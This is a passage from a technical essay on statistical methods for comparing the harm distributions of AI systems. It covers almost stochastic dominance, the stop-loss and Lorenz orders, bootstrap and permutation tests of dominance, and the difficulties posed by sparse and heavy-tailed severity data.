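The area between the stop-loss transforms of A and C is 1.39 before they cross, where A's is higher, and 8.89 after they cross, where C's is higher. The table gives the share of the total area that counts against each claim.

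| Curves compared | Against "A is no more harmful than C" | Against "C is no more harmful than A" |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedance curves | 69.2% | 30.8% |
| Stop-loss transforms | 13.5% | 86.5% |

The two rows favour different systems. The area under a stop-loss transform is half the average squared harm, so the second row gives large harms far more weight than the first does.

The 13.5% describes how the two transforms differ, but it does not show that A almost dominates C under the corrected definition. Neither system almost dominates the other under that definition, because A has the higher mean and C's share is far above 1/2. Changing the tolerance would not help. The valuation x + kx² has the same curvature at every level of harm, so the definition permits it at any tolerance, and it favours C when k is small and A when k is large.

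Baíllo and colleagues use a more general definition that covers several orders and depends only on the violation share. By that definition, A counts as "almost" no more harmful than C at any tolerance of 13.5% or more, even though A's mean harm is twice C's. An analyst who reports "almost dominance" in the stop-loss order should therefore say which definition applies and give both means.

The 13.5% also depends on the range of thresholds, and it counts only those from zero upwards. Below zero, the two transforms differ by a constant 0.5, so including those thresholds would make the area infinite. Baíllo and colleagues note that researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming that outcomes fall within a bounded range. Without an upper bound, the average squared harm has to be finite, which may not be true of a heavy-tailed distribution.

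Later work has narrowed the permitted preferences further. *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* limits how unevenly a valuation can curve but not how strongly, so in a valuation of the form x + kx², k can be arbitrarily large. *Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers* introduces a version that can also exclude extreme risk aversion. In the example, if everyone had a valuation of this form with k no greater than 1/30, they could all accept C.

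*Almost Dominance* (2023) defines a coefficient that identifies every tolerance at which almost dominance holds, so analysts need not fix a tolerance in advance, and readers can compare the coefficient with whatever tolerance seems reasonable. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) uses first- and second-order almost dominance to compare language models.

### Dominance over a range of thresholds

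Another response is to require dominance only over a chosen range of thresholds. C's exceedance curve is below A's at every threshold under 10, and A's is below C's from 10 to 50, so which system dominates depends on the range chosen.

In *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, Davidson and Duclos (2008) argue that restricted dominance is often the only useful kind that data can support. They show that a test can never establish first-order dominance over the entire range of two continuous distributions. Both exceedance probabilities approach zero at the top of the scale and one at the bottom, so near either end the gap is too small, and the observations too few, to rule out a slight crossing.

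There is also an ethical reason to compare the curves over a restricted range, which is that some differences may matter more than others. The argument comes from research on poverty. A poverty measure ignores incomes above the poverty line, so people who disagree about where to draw the line can still agree on a ranking if it holds for every line up to the highest one that any of them would defend.

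With harms, the statistical and ethical reasons conflict. Data are scarcest for the most severe events, so a statistician would cut off the top of the scale, but many people care most about that part. If the range stops at 10, a harm of 50 counts the same as a harm of 10, and C wins easily. That cutoff can be defensible for a company that bears only the first 10 units of any loss, but hardly for a regulator concerned with disasters.

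The stop-loss order can be restricted in the same way. A's transform is no higher than C's at any threshold of 6 or more. Anyone who ignores the first 6 units of harm in an event, and counts each further unit at least as heavily as the one before, can therefore accept A. This ignores a lot of harm, because A causes harm ten times as often as C and 6 of the 10 units each time would not count.

### Weighting the worst cases

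Comparing two systems by expected shortfall at a single level always produces a ranking or a tie. A and C tie at the 5% level, which many analysts would choose first, because the worst 5% of uses average exactly 10 units under both systems. A has the lower expected shortfall for any smaller share, and C for any larger one.

Expected shortfall weights every case in the worst share p equally and ignores the rest. A spectral risk measure allows other weightings. It is a weighted average of all the quantiles, with weights that add up to one and never decrease as the harm increases. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, called the weighting a risk aversion function and worked out when the resulting measure is coherent, meaning it meets a standard list of requirements in finance. One of them is that the combined risk of two holdings is never greater than the sum of their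 separate risks.

Every spectral risk measure is a weighted average of expected shortfalls at different levels (the mean is the expected shortfall over all cases), so it cannot reverse a ranking by the stop-loss order. For pairs that the order leaves unranked, the measure's ranking depends on its weights.

Suppose an analyst gives weight w to the average over the worst 1% of uses and weight 1 − w to the overall mean. A scores 1 + 9w and C scores 0.5 + 49.5w. C has the lower score only if w is less than about 0.012, so raising w from 0.01 to 0.02 reverses the ranking in favour of A, and few people could say from intuition which of those two weights is right.

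Taking the weights from a familiar utility function does not guarantee sensible results. *Spectral risk measures and the choice of risk aversion function* (2007) found very little existing guidance on how to choose the weights. It examined weights based on two popular kinds of utility function, and found that exponential functions gave risk measures with intuitive properties, while power functions could give measures with perverse ones.

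### The Lorenz order and the Gini index

The Lorenz order comes from the study of income inequality. Applied to harm, a Lorenz curve L(p) shows what share of the total harm comes from the least harmful share p of uses:

L(p) = (1/μ) × (the integral of the quantile function from 0 to p),

where μ is the mean, which must be positive and finite. If every use caused the same harm, the curve would be a straight diagonal line. The further it sags below the diagonal, the more a few uses account for the total. One distribution is less concentrated than another in the Lorenz order if its curve is nowhere lower.

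The Gini index is one minus twice the area under the curve. A's curve stays at zero until p = 0.90 and then rises in a straight line to 1, so the area is 0.05 and the Gini index is 0.90. The index is 0.98 for B, which causes 50 units of harm with probability 0.02, and 0.99 for C.

The Lorenz order compares non-negative harms by dividing each by its mean and then applying the convex order. After this division, A's harm is 10 with probability 0.10, and C's is 100 with probability 0.01. Both means are now 1, and A is below C in the convex order. Dividing by the means makes this ranking possible, but it also removes the difference in average harm, which is half as large for C as for A.

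The Lorenz order ranks distributions by how concentrated their harm is, not by how harmful they are. C is better than B by first-order dominance, but C's harm is more concentrated. Multiplying all of C's harms by 1,000 would leave its Lorenz curve unchanged. The curves also depend on including the harmless uses. Within each of A, B and C, every harmful use causes the same damage, so leaving out the harmless uses would give all three a Gini index of zero.

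The Lorenz order is more useful when combined with the mean. If X has a mean no higher than Y's and is no more concentrated than Y, then X is no more harmful in the stop-loss order. The converse fails, as B and C show.

Lorenz curves can also cross. Baíllo and colleagues compared Spanish household incomes in 2008 and 2016. The 2016 curve was at or below the 2008 curve everywhere except within the top 1% of households, so incomes had become more unequal by almost any reading, although strict Lorenz dominance did not hold. The 2018 curve was above the 2008 curve for the whole top third of the distribution, so even an "almost" ranking was not possible.

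### Does the judgement come back?

One objection to using a tolerance, a range of thresholds or a set of weights is that someone must decide how much worse a large harm is than a small one. Dominance was attractive because it didn't require that decision. Leshno and Levy acknowledged that their tolerance is "determined subjectively" and suggested calibrating it with an experiment in which researchers would raise the best outcome of one gamble until 95% of subjects chose it.

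*Economically relevant preferences for all observed epsilon* (Levy, Leshno and Leibovitch, 2010) used the choices of 400 subjects to identify the preferences people actually have, and reported that the size of the outcomes hardly affected the results. Using observed choices is better than guessing, but the study was about rules for investment decisions. How people choose between financial prospects is weak evidence of how they would weigh injuries or deaths, and even weaker evidence of what risks a developer should be allowed to impose on others.

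Defenders of these methods can reply that the judgement is unavoidable and that the methods at least make it visible. A comparison of means also relies on a judgement that every unit of harm counts equally, but analysts rarely state it. Acerbi's weighting function expresses an investor's attitude to risk in a form that others can inspect.

The reply is convincing only if the chosen number corresponds to a claim about harm that people can dispute. One such claim is that no unit of harm counts more than 2.25 times as much as any other. A critic who thinks the fortieth casualty in a night matters five times as much as the first can reject it. A bare tolerance of 13.5% of an area is much harder to dispute, because hardly anyone has a view about it. An analyst can also choose a tolerance after seeing which system it ranks as better. Fixing the tolerance beforehand prevents this, as does publishing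 the value at which the preferred system changes.

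## How bootstrap tests of dominance work

The comparisons of A, B and C have so far used exact probabilities. An analyst who has only samples can estimate the same curves, but even two samples from a single system will almost always give different curves. The analyst therefore needs to test whether the gap between the curves is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

Baringhaus and Grübel devised a test of this kind for the stop-loss order. Its null hypothesis is that X is no more harmful than Y, so a rejection is evidence that X's stop-loss transform is higher than Y's at some threshold. The test uses m outcomes from the first system and n from the second, all non-negative and independent of one another.

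### Measuring the gap between two samples

The empirical stop-loss transform is the average excess over t in a sample. For the first sample it is (1/m) × the sum of (X − t)+ over the m outcomes. Let D(t) be the first sample's transform minus the second's. There are two test statistics:

- the largest gap, √(mn/(m + n)) × the maximum of D(t) over all t
- the integrated gap, √(mn/(m + n)) × the area under the positive part of D(t).

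Thresholds where X's curve is lower add nothing to either statistic. The square-root factor offsets the shrinking of sampling error in D(t) as the samples grow, so the statistics stay on a stable scale if the two populations are identical. If X's true transform is higher somewhere, the gap there does not shrink, and the factor makes both statistics grow without limit.

Suppose four uses of one system cause harms of 0, 0, 2 and 6, and four uses of another cause 0, 1, 1 and 3.

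| Threshold t | Transform of X | Transform of Y | D(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D(t) is a straight line between neighbouring observed values, so its maximum must be at zero or at an observed value. Here the maximum is 1.0, at t = 1. The area is 0.875 + 0.875 + 0.75 + 1.125 = 3.625. With m = n = 4, the factor is √2, or 1.414, so the largest-gap statistic is 1.414 and the integrated-gap statistic is 5.127.

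With only four observations, this example just illustrates the arithmetic. If the harm of 6 had been 3, the largest gap would have been 0.25 instead of 1.0, so most of the gap depends on one outcome.

### The critical value and the switched weights

No table of critical values exists for these statistics, because their distributions depend on the unknown populations. Baringhaus and Grübel instead use a bootstrap that imitates the borderline case in which both samples come from one population:

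1. Pool the two samples, giving the first a total weight of n/(m + n) and the second a total weight of m/(m + n). Within each sample, every outcome has an equal share.
2. Draw m + n outcomes from the pool with replacement. Treat the first m as a new X sample and the other n as a new Y sample.
3. Calculate the statistic for the new samples.
4. Repeat this many times (the paper's simulations use 1,000) and find the value that only 5% of the results exceed. Reject the null hypothesis if the original statistic is larger.

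The weights in step 1 look like a misprint, because each sample gets the weight that matches the other's size. With 150 outcomes from X and 50 from Y, the X sample gets a total weight of 1/4 and the Y sample 3/4, so the computer draws each Y outcome nine times as often as each X outcome. The more common bootstrap draws every outcome equally often.

The reason for the switch is that the smaller sample contributes more noise. Write v for the variance of (X − t)+ and w for the variance of (Y − t)+. The variance of D(t) is v/m + w/n. After multiplication by the squared factor, mn/(m + n), it becomes

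(n/(m + n)) × v + (m/(m + n)) × w,

in which the switched weights appear. A pool with these weights reproduces the correct variance at every threshold in the contact set, where the two true transforms are equal. At other thresholds the pool is slightly too variable. This does little damage, because when the null hypothesis is true, X's transform is strictly lower at those thresholds, and in large samples they no longer affect the test statistic.

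Baringhaus and Grübel use an example to show why the switch is needed. X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y is 0 with probability 3/4 and 2 with probability 1/4. The means are equal and X is below Y in the stop-loss order, so every rejection is an error. Three quarters of the observations come from X. For large samples, the scaled gap at t = 0 has a variance of 0.625, but a pool with the usual weights gives 0.375, which makes the critical value too low.

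| Intended error rate | Actual rate, switched weights | Actual rate, usual weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 15.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 6.3% |

The problem disappears when the samples are the same size, because both sets of weights are then 1/2. The problem matters for AI comparisons because an established system will often have far more data than its replacement.

Baringhaus and Grübel prove that, as both samples grow, the switched version's probability of rejection at the 5% level approaches 5% if the populations are identical. It approaches a value no greater than 5% whenever X is no more harmful than Y, and 100% whenever X's transform is higher than Y's at any threshold. The proof requires the harms to have finite variance if the test uses the largest gap, and slightly more than four finite moments if it uses the integrated gap. Heavy-tailed harms may not meet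 these requirements.

When the null hypothesis is true and the population transforms touch only at isolated points, the integrated gap's error rate falls to zero as the samples grow, whereas the largest gap can still cause errors at up to the nominal rate. A and B are an example, because their means are equal and so their transforms meet at t = 0. With large samples, an analyst using the largest gap would sometimes reject the true claim that A is no more harmful than B, because A's sample mean happened to be higher, but would almost never reject it using the integrated gap.

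### Results with 30 to 50 observations

Those guarantees hold only in the limit of large samples, so Baringhaus and Grübel also simulated samples of 30 and 50 observations. They generated 1,000 pairs of samples for each combination of distributions and tested each pair at the 5% level. The table gives some of the rejection rates for 50 observations from each system. "Weibull" is the distribution with exceedance probability exp(−x²) and mean 0.89.

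| X | Y | Is X no more harmful than Y? | Largest gap rejects | Integrated gap rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | The same | Yes, identical | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| Uniform, 1/4 to 3/4 | Uniform, 0 to 1 | Yes, with equal means | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Weibull | Exponential, mean 1 | Yes, with a lower mean | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | Uniform, 1/4 to 3/4 | No, more spread out | 33.7% | 37.8% |
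| Exponential, mean 1 | Weibull | No, higher mean and heavier tail | 39.4% | 51.7% |
| Weibull | Exponential, mean 0.75 | No, higher mean | 34.6% | 8.7% |
| Exponential, mean 0.75 | Weibull | No, heavier tail | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Gamma, mean 2 | Exponential, mean 1 | No, higher throughout | 99.1% | 92.6% |

The tests keep fairly close to the intended error rate when the samples are equal in size, but with 50 observations from X and only 30 from Y they reject too often for skewed distributions. When both populations are exponential with mean 1, the error rates rise to 8.5% and 9.9%, compared with 4.0% and 2.7% for 30 observations from X and 50 from Y. This is probably because a small sample from a skewed distribution usually contains too few of the largest outcomes, which makes the system it came from look safer than it is. If X is a new system with little data, this bias favours it.

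Neither statistic is consistently more powerful. The largest gap is better at detecting a higher mean with a lighter tail, and the integrated gap is better at detecting extra spread around the same mean.

The Weibull distribution and the exponential distribution with mean 0.75 compare much as A and C do. One has the higher mean and the other has the heavier tail, so the stop-loss order ranks neither as less harmful. With 50 observations from each, the largest-gap test detects the higher mean about a third of the time. It detects the heavier tail in only 1.5% of samples, less often than it is supposed to reject a true hypothesis. The tail violation occurs only at thresholds above about 0.66 and never exceeds 0.08, and few observations are large enough to reveal it.

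All of these distributions are continuous, so the simulated data don't include a block of zeros for harmless uses. Fifty uses of system B would include one harmful use on average, so the simulations provide little evidence about how the tests perform on such data.

### Why rank tests give the wrong answer

The Wilcoxon test, also known as the Mann–Whitney test, is simpler and more familiar. It compares every X outcome with every Y outcome and counts how often the X outcome is larger. If it is larger in well over half of the pairs, we conclude that X tends to be larger.

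Baringhaus and Grübel apply it to the Weibull distribution (as X) and the exponential distribution with mean 1 (as Y). X is below Y in the stop-loss order. Yet a random X outcome is larger than a random Y outcome with probability

∫ exp(−x − x²) dx ≈ 0.546,

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. As the samples grow, the observed share settles near 0.546 while the share needed for rejection falls towards 0.5. The probability that the Wilcoxon test rejects the true ordering therefore tends to 1. Collecting more data makes the error more certain.

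The same happens with A and B. If one use of each is chosen at random, A causes more harm than B with probability 0.098, and B causes more than A with probability 0.02. With enough data, a Wilcoxon test would reject the claim that A is no more harmful than B, because it counts a harm of 50 against 10 the same as a harm of 10 against zero.

Stricter critical values would not solve this. Ranks stay the same under any strictly increasing recoding of the harms, but the stop-loss order can change. In another of the paper's examples, X is uniform between 7/16 and 9/16 and Y is uniform between 0 and 1, so X is below Y in the stop-loss order. If the analyst takes square roots, X's mean becomes 0.707 and Y's 0.667, so X is no longer below Y. A good test should rarely reject before the recoding and almost always reject after it, given enough data, but a rank test has the same probability of rejecting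 in both cases.

The objection applies only to the stop-loss order. Rank tests remain suitable for first-order dominance, which, like the tests, depends only on the order of the outcomes. For the same reason, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between exceedance curves, is a valid test of first-order dominance but not of the stop-loss order.

### Other tests of the same hypothesis

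Barrett and Donald (2003), in *Consistent Tests for Stochastic Dominance*, proposed tests for dominance of any chosen order, mainly for comparing incomes. The tests are similar to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For orders beyond the first, they obtained critical values by simulation or the bootstrap. Their second-order test applies to harms if the harms' signs are reversed.

This kind of bootstrap can resample each system's data separately, so the analyst doesn't need to choose weights for a pooled sample. Lando and Legramanti's *Bootstrap-based tests for the total time on test and the excess wealth orders* sets out the procedure for two related orders. To apply it to stop-loss transforms, the analyst would calculate a new gap D*(t) from each pair of resamples and subtract the original gap D(t). The p-value is the share of resamples in which the largest value of D*(t) − D(t) exceeds the largest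 value of D(t). This works because the true gap is never positive under the null hypothesis, so an observed positive gap is no larger than its sampling error. The method also works for matched data, such as two models' responses to the same prompts, if the analyst resamples whole pairs.

Lando and Legramanti's own test for risks concerns the excess wealth order, which implies the stop-loss order under their assumptions. Rejecting the excess wealth order therefore does not rule out the stop-loss order.

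Both kinds of bootstrap can be too cautious. Suppose two systems, X and Y, have the same probabilities for every harm above 10 units, but X causes fewer small harms. Their transforms are equal from 10 upwards, and X's is lower below that. The standard bootstrap allows for the largest gap to occur by chance at any threshold, including the low ones where X is clearly better, so it sets the critical value too high. If X were slightly worse at severe harms, the test would be less likely to detect this.

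Linton, Song and Whang addressed this in *Bootstrap tests of stochastic dominance with asymptotic similarity on the boundary* (2008) and *An improved bootstrap test of stochastic dominance* (2010). Their tests estimate the contact set and base the critical value on it. The 2010 version keeps the error rate at or below the nominal level in large samples, uniformly over the null hypothesis under regularity conditions. *Improved Nonparametric Bootstrap Tests of Lorenz Dominance* applies the same idea to Lorenz curves. With this approach, the analyst also has to choose how small an observed gap must be to count as equality.

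Permutation tests shuffle the group labels instead of drawing with replacement. The analyst pools the data, repeatedly splits them at random into groups of the original sizes, and compares the observed statistic with its values on these splits. The eight harms in the example above can be split in 70 ways, and 25 of these give a largest gap of at least 1.0. The p-value is 36%, so the gap is easily consistent with chance.

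In *Nonparametric Inference for Second Order Stochastic Dominance*, Schmid and Trede (1996) tested this approach with 10 to 30 observations in each group and 500 random splits. When the populations were identical, the error rates at the 5% level were between 4.7% and 5.7%. A permutation test that uses all possible splits and randomizes in borderline cases has exactly the right error rate in this situation, even for tiny samples.

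Schmid and Trede had no proof that the error rate stays below 5% when one distribution dominates the other but the two are not identical, and they recommended some care. Shuffling gives each outcome equal weight, as the usual bootstrap does, so the largest-gap permutation test should also have an error rate near 9.8%, above the intended 5%, in Baringhaus and Grübel's two-point example with large samples in a ratio of three to one. Schmid and Trede's simulations would not have revealed this because their groups were always equal in size.

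Schmid and Trede also tried an integral statistic, which had more power than the largest-gap statistic in their comparisons of distributions that differ in spread. It adds up negative as well as positive gaps, unlike the integrated gap of Baringhaus and Grübel, so a large advantage for X at low thresholds can cancel a violation at high ones. This is a serious weakness if rare, severe harms are the main concern.

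Since first-order dominance implies the stop-loss order, rejecting the stop-loss order also rejects first-order dominance. Schmid and Trede found that this indirect test can be more powerful than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. But the indirect test cannot detect a failure of first-order dominance between A and B, because A is below B in the stop-loss order.

If harm can take only a few known values, a likelihood-ratio test is available. Liu and Wang (2003), in *Testing for Increasing Convex Order in Several Populations*, find the probabilities that make the data most likely, first with no restriction and then subject to the stop-loss order. The unrestricted probabilities are the observed shares. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods, and it is zero when the observed shares already satisfy the order.

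In large samples the statistic follows a chi-bar-squared distribution, a weighted mixture of chi-squared distributions with different degrees of freedom. In the simplest case, two systems have equal harm rates and there are only two levels, harmful and harmless. The statistic is then zero half the time and otherwise follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so the 5% critical value is 2.71. With more levels the weights are harder to calculate, and Liu and Wang suggest simulation when there are more than four components.

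The method can test an ordering of several systems at once, such as successive versions of a model. Each level of harm needs a numerical value, so labels such as "moderate" and "severe" are not enough.

### What a failure to reject means

All the tests above take dominance as the null hypothesis, so failing to reject it does not establish that X is no more harmful. In the simulations with 50 observations per system, the tests failed to reject the false claim about the two uniform distributions in more than 60% of samples. When the violation was in the exponential tail, they failed to reject dominance in more than 96%.

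Testing the claim in both directions gives more information.

| "X is no more harmful than Y" | "Y is no more harmful than X" | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Not rejected | Not rejected | The data do not distinguish the systems |
| Rejected | Not rejected | X is worse at some threshold; Y may or may not be worse at another |
| Not rejected | Rejected | Y is worse at some threshold; X may or may not be worse at another |
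| Rejected | Rejected | The transforms cross, so the order ranks neither system as less harmful |

The last row, where both tests reject, is positive evidence that the stop-loss order cannot rank the systems. This conclusion needs no correction for running two tests. If either ordering were true, the test of that ordering would reject it at most 5% of the time in large samples, so both tests would reject together no more often than that.

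The choice of null hypothesis also affects developers' incentives. If a developer only has to show that a test did not reject "the new model is no more harmful than the old one", they are more likely to pass with a small evaluation than a large one. Taking non-dominance as the null puts the burden of proof on the developer, who then needs enough data to reject it.

### Tests that can establish dominance

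In 1994, Kaur, Rao and Singh proposed a test with non-dominance as its null hypothesis. For the stop-loss order, the analyst divides the gap in X's favour, −D(t), by its standard error at each threshold and takes the smallest of these ratios. If it is above 1.645, the analyst concludes at the 5% level that X's transform is lower throughout the range.

This rule needs no adjustment for the number of thresholds. If X does not dominate, its transform is not lower at one or more thresholds, and in large samples the ratio at any such threshold will exceed 1.645 at most 5% of the time. The rule is strict because the evidence must be strong enough at each threshold separately.

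The calculation is simple for B and C because every harmful use causes the same 50 units of harm, so the ratio is the same at every threshold below 50. A tester would need about 1,800 independent uses of each system to have an 80% chance of showing that C is no more harmful than B. Those samples would contain about 18 harmful uses of C and 36 of B.

Such a test must exclude the top of the harm scale. Suppose no X outcome exceeds a threshold t, and k of the Y outcomes exceed it by equal amounts. The ratio of the estimated difference to its standard error is then about √k, which is 1 for one outcome and 1.41 for two. It passes the critical value of 1.645 only when k reaches 3, and unequal excesses make it smaller. The test therefore cannot reject non-dominance above the third-largest harm in Y's sample, even if X caused no harm at all.

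More data raise this limit but never remove it. Baíllo and colleagues explain that a test cannot simply swap its two hypotheses, because close to any ordered pair of distributions there is usually a pair that is not ordered. For example, if one in a billion uses of C caused 60 units of harm, C would no longer be below B in the stop-loss order, but no practicable evaluation would detect this.

Davidson and Duclos avoid this problem by testing only a restricted range of thresholds. One of their procedures, based on an empirical likelihood ratio, adjusts the weights on the observed outcomes as little as possible until dominance just fails. A large adjustment counts as strong evidence of dominance. Bootstrap samples can then be drawn using the adjusted weights, which describe a population where the null hypothesis is true.

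Under first-order dominance, the range of thresholds needs both a lower and an upper limit. Under the stop-loss order, the lower limit can be zero if X has the lower mean, because the gap at t = 0 is the difference between the means. The analyst should fix the upper limit before seeing the data and state it in the conclusion. A conclusion of "no more harmful at thresholds up to $1 million" does not cover the expected loss above $1 million.

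Tests for almost dominance can cover the whole range. Baíllo and colleagues resample each system's data separately, calculate the violation share each time, and use the 95th percentile of the results as an upper bound. If this bound is no greater than the chosen tolerance, they conclude that almost dominance holds.

The upper bound on the violation share can be much higher than the estimate. In the wage data for young Spanish workers, the estimate was below 0.1% but the upper bound was 4.7%, even with 6,100 women and 9,249 men in the sample. The bound is particularly loose when two distributions are nearly identical, because the violation share then divides one tiny area by another. In the comparison of Spanish incomes in 2008 and 2010, the estimate was very small but the upper bound was large.

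Their main simulations used samples of 1,000 to 50,000 per group. The test needed larger samples to reach its intended 5% error rate when the curves crossed in the right-hand tail than when they crossed near zero. A crossing in the right-hand tail is more worrying for harms because the system with fewer harmful events has the worse extremes. The theory covers the stop-loss order if the means are equal or the range of harms is bounded, but the simulations covered only first-order and Lorenz dominance.

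### Showing that the means are equal

The convex order requires both the stop-loss order and equal means, and none of the tests above establishes that the means are equal. The Baringhaus–Grübel test can reject if X's mean is higher, but its null hypothesis allows X's mean to be lower.

An ordinary test of equal means does not help much, because equality is its null hypothesis. The standard deviation of harm per use is 3 for A and 7 for B. With 1,000 uses of each, the standard error of the difference in sample means is 0.24, so the test would usually miss a true difference of 0.3, or 30% of either system's mean.

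An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the means differ by at least a margin the analyst chose in advance. If the 90% confidence interval for the difference is entirely within the margin, the test rejects this null at the 5% level. With a margin of 0.1, a tester would need about 50,000 uses of each system for an 80% chance of showing that A and B have nearly equal means.

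Even then, we can conclude only that the means are close, because no sample can show that they are exactly equal. Equal means also make the stop-loss part harder to establish, because the two transforms then meet at t = 0, so a test with non-dominance as its null must leave out the lowest thresholds as well as the highest.

Dividing each sample by its own mean would make the sample means equal, but the comparison would then be between Lorenz curves. It is usually better to report the stop-loss order result with a confidence interval for the difference in means. The convex order is useful mainly when the means are equal by design, for example when two insurance contracts divide the same expected loss differently.

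## Sparse and heavy-tailed severity data

Suppose a tester runs 500 independent trials of a system and never sees the worst kind of event, which causes 1,000 units of harm. If the event has probability p in each trial, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)^500. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so 0.6% is the 95% upper confidence bound on the event's rate. The expected harm from such events could therefore be as high as 0.006 × 1,000 = 6 units per use, which is six times the mean harm of system A or B.

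After n clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the probability of an unseen harm is close to 3/n, because e^−3 is about 5%. If the largest possible harm is L, the unseen expected harm could be about 3L/n. Bringing this below 0.5 units, the mean harm of system C, would take about 6,000 clean trials if L is 1,000 and 600,000 if L is 100,000. We can't learn L from the trials. Cornea and Davidson (2012), in *A Parametric Bootstrap for Heavy Tailed Distributions*, recall a 1956 result of Bahadur and Savage that nobody can draw conclusions about a mean from data without restricting the possible distributions. Any sample is compatible with an event too rare to have appeared but harmful enough to account for most of the mean.

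A bootstrap resample cannot include an event that is missing from the sample, and it often omits observed events. It omits the largest of n outcomes with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%.

Suppose one of the 500 trials did cause 1,000 units of harm and the others caused none. The sample mean is 2. The bootstrap mean is 0 in 37% of resamples, 2 in another 37%, 4 in 18%, and 6 or more in the remaining 8%, so its 95th percentile is 6. An exact binomial calculation gives a 95% upper bound of about 9.5 on the mean.

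Sparse data also weaken the tests of the stop-loss order. Suppose systems X and Y are each used 500 times, X causes a few severe events of equal size, Y causes none, and all other uses are harmless. The p-value in the largest-gap bootstrap test is then about 27% with one severe event, 13% with two, 7% with three and 4% with four. At the 5% level, the test therefore rejects the claim that X is no more harmful than Y only if X causes at least four severe events. The size of the events doesn't affect the p-value, because it scales the observed and resampled gaps equally. If X's true rate of severe events were 0.6% and Y's were zero, the test would reject the claim only about 35% of the time. Testers who can't deliberately sample rare outputs can fix this only by running many more trials.

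### Comparing two Pareto tails

The heavier the tail, the more of the expected harm comes from events that a sample is likely to miss. The Pareto distribution is the simplest model of this. With a minimum harm of 1, the probability that harm exceeds x is x^−α for x ≥ 1, where α is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

For t of at least 1 and α above 1, the stop-loss transform (the area under this curve beyond t) is

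E[(X − t)+] = ∫ x^−α dx from t to infinity = t^(1−α)/(α − 1).

| Threshold t | α = 1.5 | α = 2.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.021 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.00067 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.000021 | 3,000 |

The ratio keeps growing, and making the heavier-tailed system fail less often would only delay the effect. If two systems cause harm with probabilities q and r, and their harms have indexes α and β with α smaller than β, the ratio of their transforms is

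(q/r) × ((β − 1)/(α − 1)) × t^(β−α).

The last factor grows without limit, so the heavier tail eventually lies above the lighter one, however small q is. A system with a heavier tail can therefore never be below one with a lighter tail in the stop-loss order.

This can make the order depend on events that nobody will observe. Suppose every use of one system causes some harm, with a tail index of 2.5, while only one in 1,000 uses of a second system causes harm, with a tail index of 1.5. Their mean harms per use are 1.67 and 0.003. Yet the second system's transform is higher at every threshold above 333, so the order does not rank it as less harmful. A harm above 333 happens about once in 6 million uses of the second system.

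A large difference between two tails can fail to show up in a sample of ordinary size. When α is 1.5, a harm above 100 has probability 0.001, so about 37% of samples of 1,000 contain none. With 1,000 uses of each system in the table, both estimated transforms at t = 100 would be zero in more than a third of comparisons, although the true values differ by a factor of 300.

### Which tests still apply

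If a harm has a Pareto tail with index α, its k-th moment, E[X^k], is finite only when α is greater than k. The moment conditions in Baringhaus and Grübel's proof therefore restrict the tail index.

| Tail index | Stop-loss transform | Largest-gap test | Integrated-gap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | Finite | Proof applies | Proof applies |
| Above 2, up to 4 | Finite | Proof applies | No proof |
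| Above 1, up to 2 | Finite | No proof | No proof |
| 1 or less | Infinite | No proof | No proof |

The integrated gap needs a lighter tail than the largest gap does because it adds up sampling error over all thresholds. At a high threshold t, the variance of (X − t)+ is roughly proportional to t^(2−α), so its standard deviation is roughly proportional to t^(1−α/2). The integral of this standard deviation over t, up to infinity, is finite only if α is above 4. For the largest gap, the error only has to be finite at each threshold and shrink toward zero as t rises.

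Both Pareto systems above fail the condition for the integrated gap, and the one with index 1.5 also fails the condition for the largest gap.

The simulations by Baringhaus and Grübel give little guidance on such cases. Their only Pareto distribution has index 5, which satisfies both conditions. They compared it with an exponential distribution that has the same mean and is below it in the stop-loss order, so every rejection was an error. With 50 observations from each, the largest-gap test rejected in 5.5% of samples and the integrated-gap test in 3.7%. With 50 from the exponential and 30 from the Pareto, the rates rose to 9.1% and 8.8%, above the intended 5%.

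### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

When harms have infinite variance, the bootstrap can give the wrong answer however large the sample is. In *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, Athreya (1987) considered independent observations whose suitably scaled mean converges to a stable law. Stable laws are the possible limits of scaled sums, and all except the normal distribution have infinite variance. Athreya showed that the bootstrap distribution of the mean converges to a random limit instead of to the same stable law. Two analysts with very large samples from the same system would therefore get bootstrap distributions of different shapes.

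The largest observation causes this. Among n Pareto harms, it is typically about n^(1/α), because a single harm exceeds that level with probability 1/n. With 1,000 harms and α = 1.5, this is 100. The sampling error in the total is also of order n^(1/α), so the largest harm accounts for a substantial part of the error at any sample size. A bootstrap resample may omit that harm or include it one or more times, so the resample's mean shifts in steps whose size depends on the extremes in the original sample.

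With α = 2.5, the error in the total grows as n^0.5 but the largest harm grows only as n^0.4, so the influence of any one observation shrinks as n increases.

Knight (1989), in *On the Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, gave a different proof of Athreya's result. Hall (1990), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, worked out exactly when the bootstrap distribution of the mean converges, and found that when it doesn't, a few extreme values determine its behaviour. *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) shows that the variance must be finite for even a very mild version of the bootstrap to work for almost every sequence of data.

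These results are about a single mean, but they are directly relevant to the stop-loss transform, whose value at each threshold t is the mean of (X − t)+. This variable has the same tail index as X.

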